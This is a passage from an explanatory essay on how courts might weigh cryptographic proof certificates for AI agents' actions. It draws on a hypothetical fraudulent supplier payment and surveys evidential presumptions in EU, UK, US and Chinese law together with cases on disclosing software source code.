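| Proof system | Covers the mathematics, under stated assumptions | Helps if the mathematics is different | Can find errors | No help |
| Parameters and keys | Covers the method of making them, not whether anyone kept a secret | Helps if each system has its own | Helps if the auditor can check how they were made | Limits the harm from a stolen key |
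| Verifier program | Covers it | Helps if it has its own verifier | Can find errors | No help |
| Secure chip | Does not cover physical attacks | Helps if it does not rely on the same chip | Can't rule out physical attacks | Limits the harm from a stolen key |

Machine-checked software is formally verified software whose proof a computer has confirmed. Gabbay mentions CompCert, a verified compiler, and a 2021 project that verified the equations of Cairo, another system for proving that programs ran correctly. The technique can find mistakes that people overlook. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in an Amazon database that had survived design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing.

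A machine-checked proof guarantees only the statement that the computer checked. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post on cryptography, warns that such proofs are very sensitive to the theorem's wording, which human experts often have to check. A suitable theorem about Dusk's verifier would probably have exposed the four unchecked numbers. But a theorem that assumed correct keys would not have helped FoomCash, just as Scytl's formal proof did not help Swiss Post.

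A second proof system makes forgery harder if the payment system requires both proofs, because a forger then has to fake both. The second system needs the same scrutiny as the first. Optimism's *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* (2026) reports that an audit found three faults in a backup proof system for a group of blockchains. No money was at risk, because none of the affected chains was relying on it yet.

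Two teams can also make the same mistake. Chaliasos and colleagues trace the serious Frozen Heart errors to incomplete descriptions in the original research papers. Programmers working separately from the same paper could easily have shared the error. Haines and colleagues found unsafe ways of making public values in several other voting libraries, though mostly in prototypes or parts that real elections had not used. Even two perfect proof systems would both accept the fraudster's bank account if they shared a specification.

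Audits do find real problems. *Google Longfellow* (2025) reports that Trail of Bits spent 4.6 weeks of work on Google's zero-knowledge software in August 2025 and found 13 issues, two of them serious. One serious issue was that the software did not check the identity of the set of equations it was loading. But auditors examine one version for a limited time, and the Swiss case shows that they can miss a flaw in the most important part of a system. Public code gives more people a chance to find such a flaw.

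Sometimes developers also have to act quickly. ZKsync's *Incident Report* describes the blockchain project's emergency update for a fault that could have broken the link between parts of its proof. Nobody had exploited the fault, which ZKsync credits to its several layers of defence. A payment firm could similarly cap its agent's daily payouts so that one false proof could not empty its account.

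Replacing keys shortens the time a stolen key is useful. It can't repair proofs made with the old key, and new keys from the same careless setup would be no better. The firm should record when it used each key, because an expert who learns that one was stolen in June needs to know which payments relied on that key.

For a payment like the one to supplier 42, the simplest safeguard is to keep the data. If the firm can show an expert the supplier list and purchase order, the expert can check all three conditions in a few minutes without trusting the compiler, the keys or the chip. The expert would still need evidence that these were the records the agent used, such as a copy that an outsider had held since the day of the payment.

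## Where does the law already favour certified records and systems?

Some of the existing laws that come closest to favouring a certified AI action let a court presume that a record is unaltered. Others concern a company's conduct, such as whether it took reasonable care. None of them presumes that an action was correct because it has a valid proof. If the firm in the invented dispute cited one of these laws to support its certificate, the court would have to check which fact the law presumes.

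### Seals, timestamps and ledgers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, governs electronic signatures and similar services. It creates legal presumptions for several of these services if the provider is "qualified", meaning that a national supervisor has approved it and continues to oversee it. Courts presume that data under a qualified electronic seal, an organisation's version of a signature, is unaltered and came from the stated source. They presume that a qualified timestamp gives the correct date and time and that the data it covers has not changed since. Amendments in 2024 added electronic ledgers, which can include blockchains. Courts presume that the entries in a qualified ledger are unaltered and in the correct order.

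Suppose a French firm keeps its supplier list on a qualified ledger, and somebody enters a fraudster's account under a supplier's name. A court would presume that the entry is unaltered and in the correct order, but not that the account belongs to the supplier or that a particular person made the entry. A ledger must establish where its entries came from to qualify, but the presumption covers only their order and integrity.

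Courts may also consider unqualified seals and ledgers, but without the presumption. The firm's proof certificate would probably count as unqualified, because the firm's own software made it. The firm could pay a qualified provider to seal each certificate. A court would then presume that the certificate was unaltered and came from the firm, but not that the payment was right.

Qualified providers also accept a burden of proof in return. If a provider's breach of the Regulation causes damage, the court presumes that the provider acted intentionally or negligently unless the provider proves otherwise. A firm that certified its own agent and asked a court to presume the agent correct would benefit from a presumption without accepting this burden.

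### Blockchain laws in Vermont and China

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share, with hashes linking the entries. *Blockchain enabling*, a section of the Vermont Statutes, allows a blockchain record into evidence with a sworn declaration from a qualified person. The declaration must state when the record was entered in the blockchain and when it was retrieved, and confirm that keeping such records there was a regular practice. The court then presumes that the record is authentic, that the recorded time is correct, and that the person identified by the blockchain as making the entry did so.

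Vermont's legislators limited these presumptions so that they do not cover the "truthfulness, validity, or legal status" of the record's contents. The presumptions also put only an evidential burden on the opponent.

The presumption about identity could still harm the clerk. If the firm's supplier list were on a blockchain and the change to supplier 42 carried her digital key, a Vermont court would presume that she had made it. Evidence that she was on a train without her computer might rebut this. But if she had been alone at her desk when an outsider used her key, her own denial might be her only evidence.

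The statute also lists the questions to which courts may apply the presumptions, including who owns money and who transferred it. The firm's lawyer could cite that list to argue that a blockchain entry shows who owned the account. The limit on truthfulness should defeat the argument, because the entry is only somebody's statement about the owner.

Chinese courts reached a similar position through cases. China Justice Observer, a website about Chinese law, traces their acceptance of blockchain evidence to a 2018 dispute in which a media company accused a website's owner of copying an article. Since August 2021, the Supreme People's Court's *Online Litigation Rules of the People's Courts* (2021) have let judges presume that nobody has tampered with data since it was uploaded to a blockchain, unless there is sufficient evidence to the contrary.

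If the other side objects on reasonable grounds, the judge considers whether the storage platform meets national or industry standards. The judge also considers whether a party has an interest in the platform and has interfered with how it collected or stored the evidence. A firm that ran its own blockchain would therefore have more to explain than one that used an independent service.

The Chinese rules are most useful to someone like the clerk when the data may have been false before its upload. If she gave evidence or grounds for thinking so, the judge could require the firm to prove the data authentic. She could point out that the money had reached a fraudster, which is surely a reasonable ground for doubting the supplier record. The judge could look at where the data came from, how the system generated it and what third parties say about it. If the firm could offer no evidence or reasonable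 grounds, and nothing else supported the data, the judge would have to refuse to confirm it as authentic.

Another of the Chinese rules is much harsher, but it covers only the platform where parties file documents and attend hearings. The court treats anything done through a person's account there as that person's act, unless evidence proves that someone stole the account or that the system made an error. If a court applied the same rule to an employee's password, the employee would have to prove that someone stole it.

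| Rule | What the court presumes or may presume | What someone must still prove about supplier 42 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, qualified seal | The data is unaltered and came from the stated source | That the source's data was true |
| EU, qualified timestamp | The date and time are right, and the data is unaltered | That the data was true at that time |
| EU, qualified ledger | The entries are unaltered and in the right order | Who made the entry, and that it was true |
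| Vermont, blockchain record | The record is authentic, and its time and author are as recorded | That the account belonged to the supplier |
| China, blockchain record | Nobody has tampered with the data since its upload | That the data was true before its upload, if the clerk gives grounds for doubt |

### Cards, PINs and passwords

Payment law gives records less weight. In the UK, when a customer denies having authorised a payment, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* require the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical breakdown or other deficiency in its service affected it. Even then, the recorded use of a card or other payment instrument is "not in itself necessarily sufficient" to prove that the customer authorised the payment, or that the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. A bank that alleges fraud or gross negligence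 must give the customer supporting evidence.

The rule comes from EU law. *The Payment Services Regulations 2009* already contained it, and the online legal library Better Regulation reproduces another country's version, which has nearly the same wording.

Disputes about cash machines and bank cards show why customers need this protection. In 1992 John Munden, a police officer in Cambridgeshire, complained to the Halifax building society about withdrawals he said he had not made. Prosecutors charged him with attempted deception for making the complaint, and magistrates convicted him. He won his appeal in 1996, after the Halifax refused to let his expert examine its computer systems.

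Munden's card had only a magnetic stripe, which is easy to copy. British banks later introduced chip cards, which are much harder to copy, but customers still disputed withdrawals. Alain Job sued the Halifax over £2,100 that someone had withdrawn from his account in 2006. The bank's records indicated that the machines had read his card's chip and that the person had entered the right PIN. In 2009 a county court judge found it more likely than not that someone had used Job's own card and PIN, so Job lost.

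In 2010 Steven Murdoch and colleagues at the University of Cambridge showed how a thief could pay in a shop with a stolen card without knowing its PIN. The thief connects the card to the shop's terminal through a small device and types any four digits. The terminal sends the digits to the card for checking, but the device intercepts them and replies that they are correct. The card never receives a PIN, so it behaves as if the customer were signing a receipt. It produces a genuine cryptographic code for the payment, and the shop's receipt reads "Verified by PIN".

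This attack did not work at cash machines, where the bank checks the PIN itself, so it can't explain Job's withdrawals. But it closely resembles the firm's problem. The card's code was good evidence that the card had taken part in the payment, but no evidence that the customer had typed the PIN. Anyone who knew only that the cryptography was sound could easily have believed everything on the receipt.

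The word "necessarily" allows a judge to still find a bank's records convincing, particularly if the customer's account of events is weak. The rule only prevents the bank from treating a recorded PIN as conclusive proof.

Payment law also has a rule that works more like a conclusive presumption. Under regulation 90 of the 2017 Regulations, a bank that sends money to the account number on the payment order is treated in law as having executed the payment correctly, whoever owns the account. This is perhaps the closest existing law comes to treating an action as correct because it met a specification. The rule settles a question between a bank and its customer, and leaves open whether the customer's clerk was honest.

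The firm would therefore probably bear the loss of the £9,600 payment unless it could recover the money from the fraudster or from someone at fault. It had given its agent the power to pay, so it could hardly deny having authorised the order, and the bank sent the money where the order directed. A firm in this position has a strong reason to look for an employee to blame.

The position is less clear for a consumer who lets an AI agent shop for her, because the Regulations do not mention AI agents. Payment companies have begun to fill the gap with schemes such as Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, in which the customer signs a digital "mandate" describing what the agent may buy. If her mandate allows one pair of shoes for up to £80 and the agent buys a £300 coat, the mandate is good evidence that she didn't authorise the purchase. If the agent buys £80 shoes in the wrong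 size, she has probably authorised the payment and will have to rely on the shop's returns policy. If she says that someone else used her phone to sign the mandate, the rule about recorded use should apply to her signature much as it does to a PIN.

### Contracts that settle the evidence in advance

Businesses can create their own presumptions by contract. A conclusive-evidence clause makes one side's record or certificate final. In *Bache v Banque Vernes* (1973), a bank guaranteed a customer's debts to commodity brokers and agreed that a notice from the brokers would be conclusive evidence of the amount due. The bank later disputed the figure, but the English Court of Appeal enforced the clause, so the bank had to pay.

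Such clauses save time when both sides are experienced and the record is usually right. The company that sold the firm its agent might propose a clause making a valid certificate conclusive evidence that the agent performed correctly. If the firm agreed, it would have great difficulty recovering the £9,600 from the seller, even if the seller had written the specification and left the bank account out of it.

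The clause would not bind the clerk, who did not sign it, and it could not relieve the prosecution of its duty to prove a crime. But her employment contract might make her responsible for every change under her password. That could decide a civil claim, as Lee Castleton's signed accounts did.

The law limits these bargains in some fields. British consumer law treats a contract term as potentially unfair if it unduly restricts the consumer's evidence or makes the consumer prove something the business should have to prove. Larger businesses can agree with their banks to give up the payment rule about recorded use, but consumers, charities and very small businesses can't. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), an article by the American law firm Goodwin, explains that under Colorado's new law, the developers and users of AI systems can't use contracts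 to shift responsibility for discrimination claims.

Vermont's blockchain statute encourages some of these agreements. If the parties have agreed on a way to verify blockchain records, a certified copy in that form shows what the record contains. This seems harmless, because the parties have agreed only on how to read the record and can still dispute whether it is true.

### Following a standard

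The EU's AI Act also creates a presumption for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that score applicants for jobs or loans. Under Article 40, these systems are presumed to meet the Act's requirements for them if they follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standards cover, so following a standard on keeping logs creates no presumption that a system is accurate enough. It also applies only to the system's compliance with the Act, not to whether any particular decision was right.

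This helps companies a good deal, because a standard can turn the Act's broad requirements into tests that engineers know how to run. Regulators can begin by checking those tests instead of arguing about what the Act means.

eIDAS uses the same method and shows how presumptions can build on one another. A ledger that follows the Commission's chosen standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements for a qualified ledger, provided that a qualified provider runs it. A court then presumes that its entries are unaltered. By the end of this process a judge is relying on a technical standard that neither party may have read, though still only for the order and integrity of the entries.

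The firm's payment agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, because paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of sensitive uses. If the agent were high-risk, and if a harmonised standard recommended proof certificates, the firm could use its certificates to show a regulator that it had followed the standard. The firm would still have to prove separately that the payment to supplier 42 was right.

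### California's retreat from a safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it has met certain conditions. SB 813, a California bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, originally offered a very strong one. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, covers the March 2025 version, under which the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI systems. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, its certification would have been a defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

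At the committee's hearing in April, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. By July 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission that would write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Amendments in August removed the commission as well. Both houses then passed the bill by large majorities, and the governor signed it on 9 September, as LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records.

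GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reprints the final text, which contains no defence and no presumption. A state agency has until the start of 2028 to set out how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", and no company has to use one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

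| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit | What the injured person would have to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a defence for everyone involved | Prove intentional misconduct |
| After the hearing in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer of a certified system took due care | Bring admissible evidence that the court finds contrary to the presumption |
| Law of September 2026 | An audit is one piece of evidence | Nothing extra |

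The final wording is even weaker than it looks, because it refers to performing an audit, not to passing it. An injured person could use the same audit to show that the company knew about a fault.

Other states have been similarly cautious. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have presumed that a company that complied with it had used reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but the state repealed the Act before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it is due to apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care, so the old presumption has nothing to apply to.

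Fathom, the non-profit organisation that sponsored SB 813, has promoted the same idea elsewhere. Virginia has ordered a study of it, according to Fathom (2026). Connecticut's legislature has passed a pilot programme with up to five verification bodies. Fathom, which supports the law, says that companies whose systems pass verification will gain "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. That phrase could mean anything from a presumption to ordinary evidence.

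The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It still allows evidence about what caused the harm and about the comparative fault of other people. If the real supplier 42 sued a Californian firm for the missing £9,600, the firm could not simply blame its agent, but it could offer the agent's certificate as evidence that the clerk was at fault.

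### Do safe harbours make companies more careful?

Supporters of SB 813 argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary regulation. They said independent experts could revise their standards quickly, and companies would volunteer for scrutiny in return for legal certainty. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), Fathom envisioned that a company meeting a heightened standard of care in an area such as children's safety would gain protection from certain levels of liability.

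The Senate committee's staff thought the original defence would have had the opposite effect. They imagined a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued the company or the developer for negligence. The staff also worried that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, had named itself as one of the few bodies able to do the certifying.

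The disagreement depends on how many claims the presumption defeats, as an invented example shows. Suppose an extra safety test costs a developer $200,000 and would prevent injuries worth $1 million. If every injured person can recover compensation, the test saves the developer a net $800,000, so the developer runs it. Under complete immunity, the test prevents no liability, and a developer who cares only about money skips it. A presumption falls between the two. If it defeats half the claims, the test still prevents $500,000 of liability, so the developer runs it. If it defeats more than 80% of them, the test costs the developer more than it saves.

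But injured people often can't prove what went wrong inside an AI system. If only one in ten succeeds under ordinary law, the developer expects to pay just $100,000, so it skips the test even without a safe harbour. A certification scheme that required the test would then make people safer. This is the best argument for safe harbours, but it holds only if the standard includes the tests that matter.

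A safe harbour is therefore most dangerous where the standard omits something. The firm's three conditions for payments, for example, do not cover the bank account. If a court presumed that the firm had taken due care because it met those conditions, the firm would have little financial reason to add a fourth covering the account, even after several frauds. If liability instead depended on what was reasonable, each fraud would make the omission harder to defend.

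The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, told the Senate committee that courts can already consider a company's compliance with a good standard. The final version of SB 813 is close to their position, but it does not satisfy the software industry. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that companies will feel obliged to buy audits as protection against lawsuits if courts must treat audits as relevant. It wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence.

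That worry is reasonable, but much of it would remain under any rule that gives audits some weight. If a good audit can help a company in court, a jury will wonder why another company didn't have one. However, the Act creates no liability solely for failing to follow a standard.

### Presuming that the product was defective

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), contains presumptions that work against producers. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The date was originally 9 December, and the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) set out the change.

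As before, an injured person must normally prove the damage, the defect and the causal connection between them. But a court will presume a defect in three situations: the producer fails to disclose relevant evidence the court has required, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or the damage came from an obvious malfunction. A court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. It can presume the causal connection on the same basis. The producer may rebut any of these presumptions.

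Suppose a robot lawnmower injures a child, and its maker has a valid proof that the mower stayed inside its programmed boundary. The family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible and asks for the maker's test results and reports of earlier accidents. If the maker fails to hand over what the court requires, the court presumes that the mower was defective. If the maker does disclose the records, it can use its proof to rebut a claim that the mower left the lawn. The family can still argue that a mower should stop when a child is in front of it, because a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

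Breaking a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption that a product is defective, but there is no presumption of safety for complying. Compliance relieves a producer of liability only if it proves that the legal requirements themselves caused the defect. The producer also cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person. A certificate under the AI Act or any other scheme would only be evidence in the producer's favour.

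Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes an earlier European ruling, from 2015, about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The EU's highest court held that a device could count as defective because devices of its type failed unusually often. The patient did not have to show that his own device was faulty. The same reasoning could help someone harmed by a version of a program with a known bug.

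Under the Directive, a producer that withholds evidence, as the Post Office did, may lose the case as a result. But the Directive would not have rescued the sub-postmasters. It deals with compensation, not criminal trials, and it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover a false debt or the firm's missing £9,600.

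## What does a person need in order to challenge a certified action?

To challenge the firm's certificate, the clerk needs records and software that other people control. If a court presumes the agent was not at fault, she needs this evidence to rebut the presumption. Even without a presumption, she would want most of it, because a jury that hears only about a valid proof may well believe the firm.

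### What she would ask for

| What she needs | What it could show | Who has it | Does the proof hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification in readable form, with its earlier versions | That nothing checks the bank account, or that someone changed the rules shortly before the payment | The firm, or the company that sold it the agent | Only if the firm keeps its rules secret |
| The compiler and verifier, with their version numbers | Whether a known fault affects this certificate | The software's makers, some of whom publish their code | No |
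| The supplier list and purchase order behind the proof | Whether they were the firm's real records | The firm | Yes, if they were private inputs |
| The change history of supplier 42's record, and the sign-in log | Who edited the bank details, when and from where | The firm, or the company that hosts its database | Not part of the proof |
| Lists of known faults and repairs | Whether the software has gone wrong in this way before | The makers of the agent, database and proof software | Not part of the proof |
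| Other disputed payments | Whether the same thing has happened to other people | The firm, its bank and the agent's seller | Not part of the proof |
| An expert | What the rest of it means | She has to find and pay one | Not applicable |

A zero-knowledge proof therefore hides less of what the clerk needs than its name suggests. It hides the private input, and the firm can also hide the specification by publishing only a commitment to it. The clerk would still lack the other records if the firm had offered an ordinary printout instead. But the certificate gives the firm a new reason to refuse her requests, since it can say that the agent has already been mathematically proved to have behaved correctly.

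She should probably ask for the change history first. If it shows that someone edited supplier 42's bank details from an unfamiliar computer while she was on a train, she may not need to understand the proof. PROBabLE Futures would also require whoever relies on a system to disclose whether anyone could access it remotely, which the sub-postmasters needed to know. The code matters more if she disputes what the system recorded, for example because it attributed someone else's edit to her.

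### The case for proving without disclosing

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, doubt that publishing a program's code does much to help the people its decisions affect. Most people can't read code, and even experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do. If a system learned its rule from data, the code may not contain the rule. Publishing a rule can also defeat its purpose. For example, tax cheats would avoid whatever signs the tax authority was known to look for. And a taxpayer who has read the rule may still wonder whether the authority used it in her case.

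One proposal is for an organisation to make cryptographic commitments to its policy, the data in a particular case and the decision it reached. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the policy, applied to the data, gives that decision. If someone challenges the decision, a court can order the organisation to reveal the policy and data, and check whether they match the commitments.

This would help the clerk, because the firm could not later give the court an altered supplier list. The firm could still lose or destroy the original, or refuse to hand it over. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court might then punish the firm and assume the missing file would have hurt its case, much as American courts can when a party deliberately fails to preserve electronic evidence.

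*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to litigation. One example is the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program that New York City's medical examiner used from 2011 to analyse DNA mixtures from crime scenes. The examiner's office called the program proprietary and refused to show defence lawyers the code or give their experts a copy to test. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to reveal the code, and a defence expert found an undisclosed function that sometimes discarded data without alerting the user.

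They don't think FST itself deserved secrecy, and the judge had found no legitimate proprietary interest in hiding it. But they describe a procedure for a similar program with a good reason for secrecy. A regulator approves the program and signs it digitally. Whenever prosecutors present a result, they attach a proof that the signed program produced it from the DNA data in the case. The defence can check the proof without seeing the code. Software that finds child abuse images online would be a better candidate than FST, because offenders could evade it if they knew how it worked.

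*Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (Bitan, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) presents a working prototype that applies zero-knowledge proofs to secret investigative software. The prototype shows that the technique is feasible. It is harder to decide whether a defendant who can check only certain claims about the software has had a fair chance to contest it.

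### The case for open logs

Hicks thinks proofs of compliance mainly help honest operators, who can use them to show that they followed their rules. An operator that broke its rules has no such proof, but the person it harmed may have no evidence of what happened either. A judge who asks why a payment passed gets no explanation beyond "computer says yes". Hicks prefers tamper-evident logs of what a system does, with the people affected able to read the entries that concern them.

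Hicks compares two designs for supervising officials who seek private information. Frankle and colleagues' design uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that secret surveillance requests went through the proper legal process, and publishes statistics about them. The other design, by Hicks and colleagues, logs every request for data. Auditors can read the whole log, and members of the public can look up requests about themselves. The first design keeps more secret, but it reveals little about what went wrong if an official skips a step. The log gives someone a particular request to dispute. Hicks compares what the two designs make possible, and has not measured how often people would use the log to catch an abuse.

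A log like this could have helped the clerk before any dispute. If the firm had shown her every edit made under her password, she might have noticed one that wasn't hers and stopped the payment.

Hicks also describes a case that Uber drivers from the UK brought in Amsterdam after the company's system banned them for alleged fraud. The court let them contest the ban and ordered Uber to disclose, among other things, the data the system had used. A proof that the software had run correctly would not have shown whether that data was fair. Hicks thinks people should be able to get such information without a long and expensive lawsuit.

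### What each side concedes

Neither side claims that a proof shows the rule is good. Kroll and colleagues write that verifying a program does not show "whether the specification is sufficiently detailed, correct, lawful" or good policy. Bamberger and colleagues concede that a proof about false data is legally meaningless, that disclosing less makes mistakes harder to find, and that organisations that can easily produce proofs might be tempted to hide things they would otherwise have revealed. Hicks accepts that his logs protect confidentiality less well than proofs do, and that the right balance depends on the data. Like all logs, his also miss events that nobody recorded.

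Kroll and colleagues differ from Hicks on whom to distrust and what to keep secret by default. They worry that people will game the rules, so they would keep the policy and data secret until a court has a reason to open them. Hicks would design the system on the assumption that the operator may be hostile to scrutiny, as the Post Office was when it kept the Known Error Log from defendants.

The FST case tests both views. The defence expert argued that the examiner's office must have added the hidden function after the regulator approved the program. If he was right, and the regulator had signed one exact version, prosecutors could not have made a valid proof. The defence would then have known at once that something was wrong. But if the function had been in the approved version, every proof would have been valid. Defence lawyers could hardly have demanded a proof about a function they didn't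 know existed, so someone had to read the code to find it. Bamberger and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, which they describe as the loss of "serendipitous" discoveries.

Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, makes the related objection to Kroll and colleagues that bias often comes from wider social processes and not from the code, so a company can apply its stated rule perfectly and still discriminate.

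In response to the general worry about secrecy, Kroll and colleagues point out that courts often decide cases on partial information, as when judges exclude hearsay or illegally obtained evidence. But those rules mostly limit what a jury hears. The clerk's own lawyer can't see the material, and so can't tell the judge what is missing.

Most of their arguments against transparency are also arguments against publication. If the firm published its £10,000 limit, fraudsters would know to ask for £9,600. Showing the specification to one clerk's lawyer and expert under a confidentiality order carries much less risk. The two positions are therefore easier to combine in a lawsuit than in public debate. The firm can commit to its records when it makes each payment, and the court can order it to reveal them to the other side when someone brings a serious dispute.

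### What courts have ordered, and what experts found

New Jersey courts have dealt with this question at least twice. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the state's Supreme Court ordered the maker of the Alcotest 7110 breathalyser to hand over the device's source code for independent review. The reviewers found significant errors. English judges based their presumption partly on breath-testing machines, so even the devices that seem to suit it best can have faulty code. But an error in the code does not necessarily make a reading wrong.

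In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court considered a program that is much harder to check. Prosecutors accused Pickett of taking part in a fatal shooting in Jersey City. Police had recovered a revolver and a ski mask along his escape route. Some of the DNA samples were unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, estimates how much better the data fits the suspect than an unrelated person. It identified Pickett as a source of the DNA on the revolver and the mask.

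The program's author, Mark Perlin, testified about its reliability for two days. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code before questioning him, but the trial judge refused. The appeal judges reversed that decision, saying that without the code Pickett was "relegated to blindly accepting the company's assertions as to its reliability".

The prosecution had produced 36 studies that tested the program. Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, two computer scientists who supported Pickett's appeal, told the court that 35 of the studies involved current or former employees of the company or of law enforcement agencies, and had not considered the code. They added that the program could give correct results for the samples in those studies and still give wrong results for others.

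The judges gave Pickett access to the code and to testing records, design documents, bug reports, change logs and the program's requirements, which is close to the clerk's list. A defendant must first show a "particularized need" for such material. The trial judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's secrets, and anything else particular to the case.

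To protect those secrets, the judges required a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. According to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code*, they said such an order must have "teeth" and listed penalties for breaking it, including criminal contempt and loss of a professional licence.

The Appellate Division relied heavily on the findings of earlier inspections. New York's medical examiner stopped using FST, which had featured in thousands of prosecutions. Analysts also found coding errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, after its makers had to reveal the code in 2015. Heimdahl and Matthews reported at least 13 faults and said that one of them affected 60 criminal cases and led to new figures in 24.

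These examples came mostly from people arguing for access, who had no reason to collect inspections that found nothing. They show that reading the code can uncover faults that testing and years of use had missed, but they don't show how often this happens. Bamberger and colleagues note that American courts usually accept claims that software must stay secret for security reasons, so outsiders have inspected few of these programs.

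*Pickett* was an American criminal case about new DNA software called TrueAllele, so the clerk could use the case only as a comparison. Its reasoning fits her situation quite well, because she too faces a new technology and a witness who vouches for it. The firm's stronger point is that its certificate contains a proof her expert can check independently, while TrueAllele's results came with nothing similar. She could answer that her expert can check the proof but not the supplier record it depends on.

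Judges can also reject a machine's output without inspecting the program. PROBabLE Futures describes an Ohio case, reported in the press in January 2025, in which police used a face-recognition match to obtain a search warrant. The judge compared the match to an anonymous tip, ruled that it was not enough to justify the search, and excluded the alleged murder weapon police had found. The ruling was about the warrant and did not settle whether a defendant may examine the software.

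### Who can afford to ask?

The test in *Pickett* is hard to pass without an expert, because someone has to explain to the judge why the code matters before the defence can see it. Pickett's expert was Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had already reviewed the code of FST and STRmix. In another New Jersey case, the Appellate Division set aside an order to hand over the algorithms of BULLETTRAX, a ballistics-imaging device, because the defence had not yet shown enough need for them.

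Pickett also had a public defender, and groups including the Innocence Project and the American Civil Liberties Union's New Jersey branch argued on his side. A clerk accused over a missing £9,600 is unlikely to attract that kind of help. If an expert charged £1,000 a day and needed ten days to study the agent, the compiler and the proof software, the review would cost £10,000, which is more than the clerk is accused over. The firm can spread the same cost over every payment its agent makes, and the agent's seller can spread it over all its customers.

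Kroll and colleagues suggest that courts appoint their own technical experts. This could save the clerk from paying for one, although a single court expert might make a mistake that an opposing expert would have caught. They also suggest letting several experts test a system.

Reusing earlier work would save more. If an expert has already examined the same version of the verifier for another defendant, the clerk's expert could start from that report. A strict protective order could prevent this by keeping the findings as secret as the code. A judge could instead protect the code but let the expert publish a description of any fault, without details that would help a competitor or a thief.

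### Pooling many disputes

Some faults are almost impossible to recognise in a single case. Fujitsu learned how widespread the Dalmellington fault might be only when it searched its records for the pattern one branch had reported. Hicks argues that because courts considered the Horizon prosecutions one at a time, a defendant with little money could never establish that the system was unreliable. The later group lawsuit let sub-postmasters pool their money and evidence.

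Pooling reports from many firms can reveal a pattern. Suppose 500 firms use the same payment agent, and on average two of them a month lose money because someone has changed a supplier's bank details. In the month after a software update, ten firms do. If the frauds were unrelated and the usual rate still applied, ten or more would occur in a month only about once in 21,500 months. But each firm sees only one fraud, which looks like an ordinary theft by someone with access to the records.

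The cluster would not prove that the update was faulty, because one gang might have attacked all ten firms. Either explanation is better for the clerk than the firm's, because both suggest a cause outside her office. An insider could still have been responsible at her own firm.

She would have trouble finding the other nine cases. The agent's seller is in the best position to see the pattern but may not want to look. Its customers may not want anyone to know they lost money. Even if she gathers every complaint, the collection will be lopsided, because people rarely complain about errors in their favour. If the same fault sometimes sends a supplier too much money, the evidence will be in the seller's records, not among the complaints. Kroll and colleagues make a similar point about relying on individuals to audit their own decisions, and warn that even experts who pool their efforts may not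 find the problem.

Zero-knowledge proofs could help here. Bamberger and colleagues describe how two companies in a trade secrets dispute could learn how many customers appear on both their lists without showing each other the lists. Two defrauded firms could use the same method to compare the bank accounts that received their disputed payments. If the account that received the £9,600 had also received money from the other firm, the clerk would have good evidence of an outside fraudster, and neither firm would have to reveal its other suppliers' details. Her own firm could defeat the comparison by leaving that account off its list. Bamberger and colleagues therefore say that something outside the proof, such as an independent auditor or a court order with penalties for disobedience, has to tie it to the real data.

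## How much weight should a valid proof carry?

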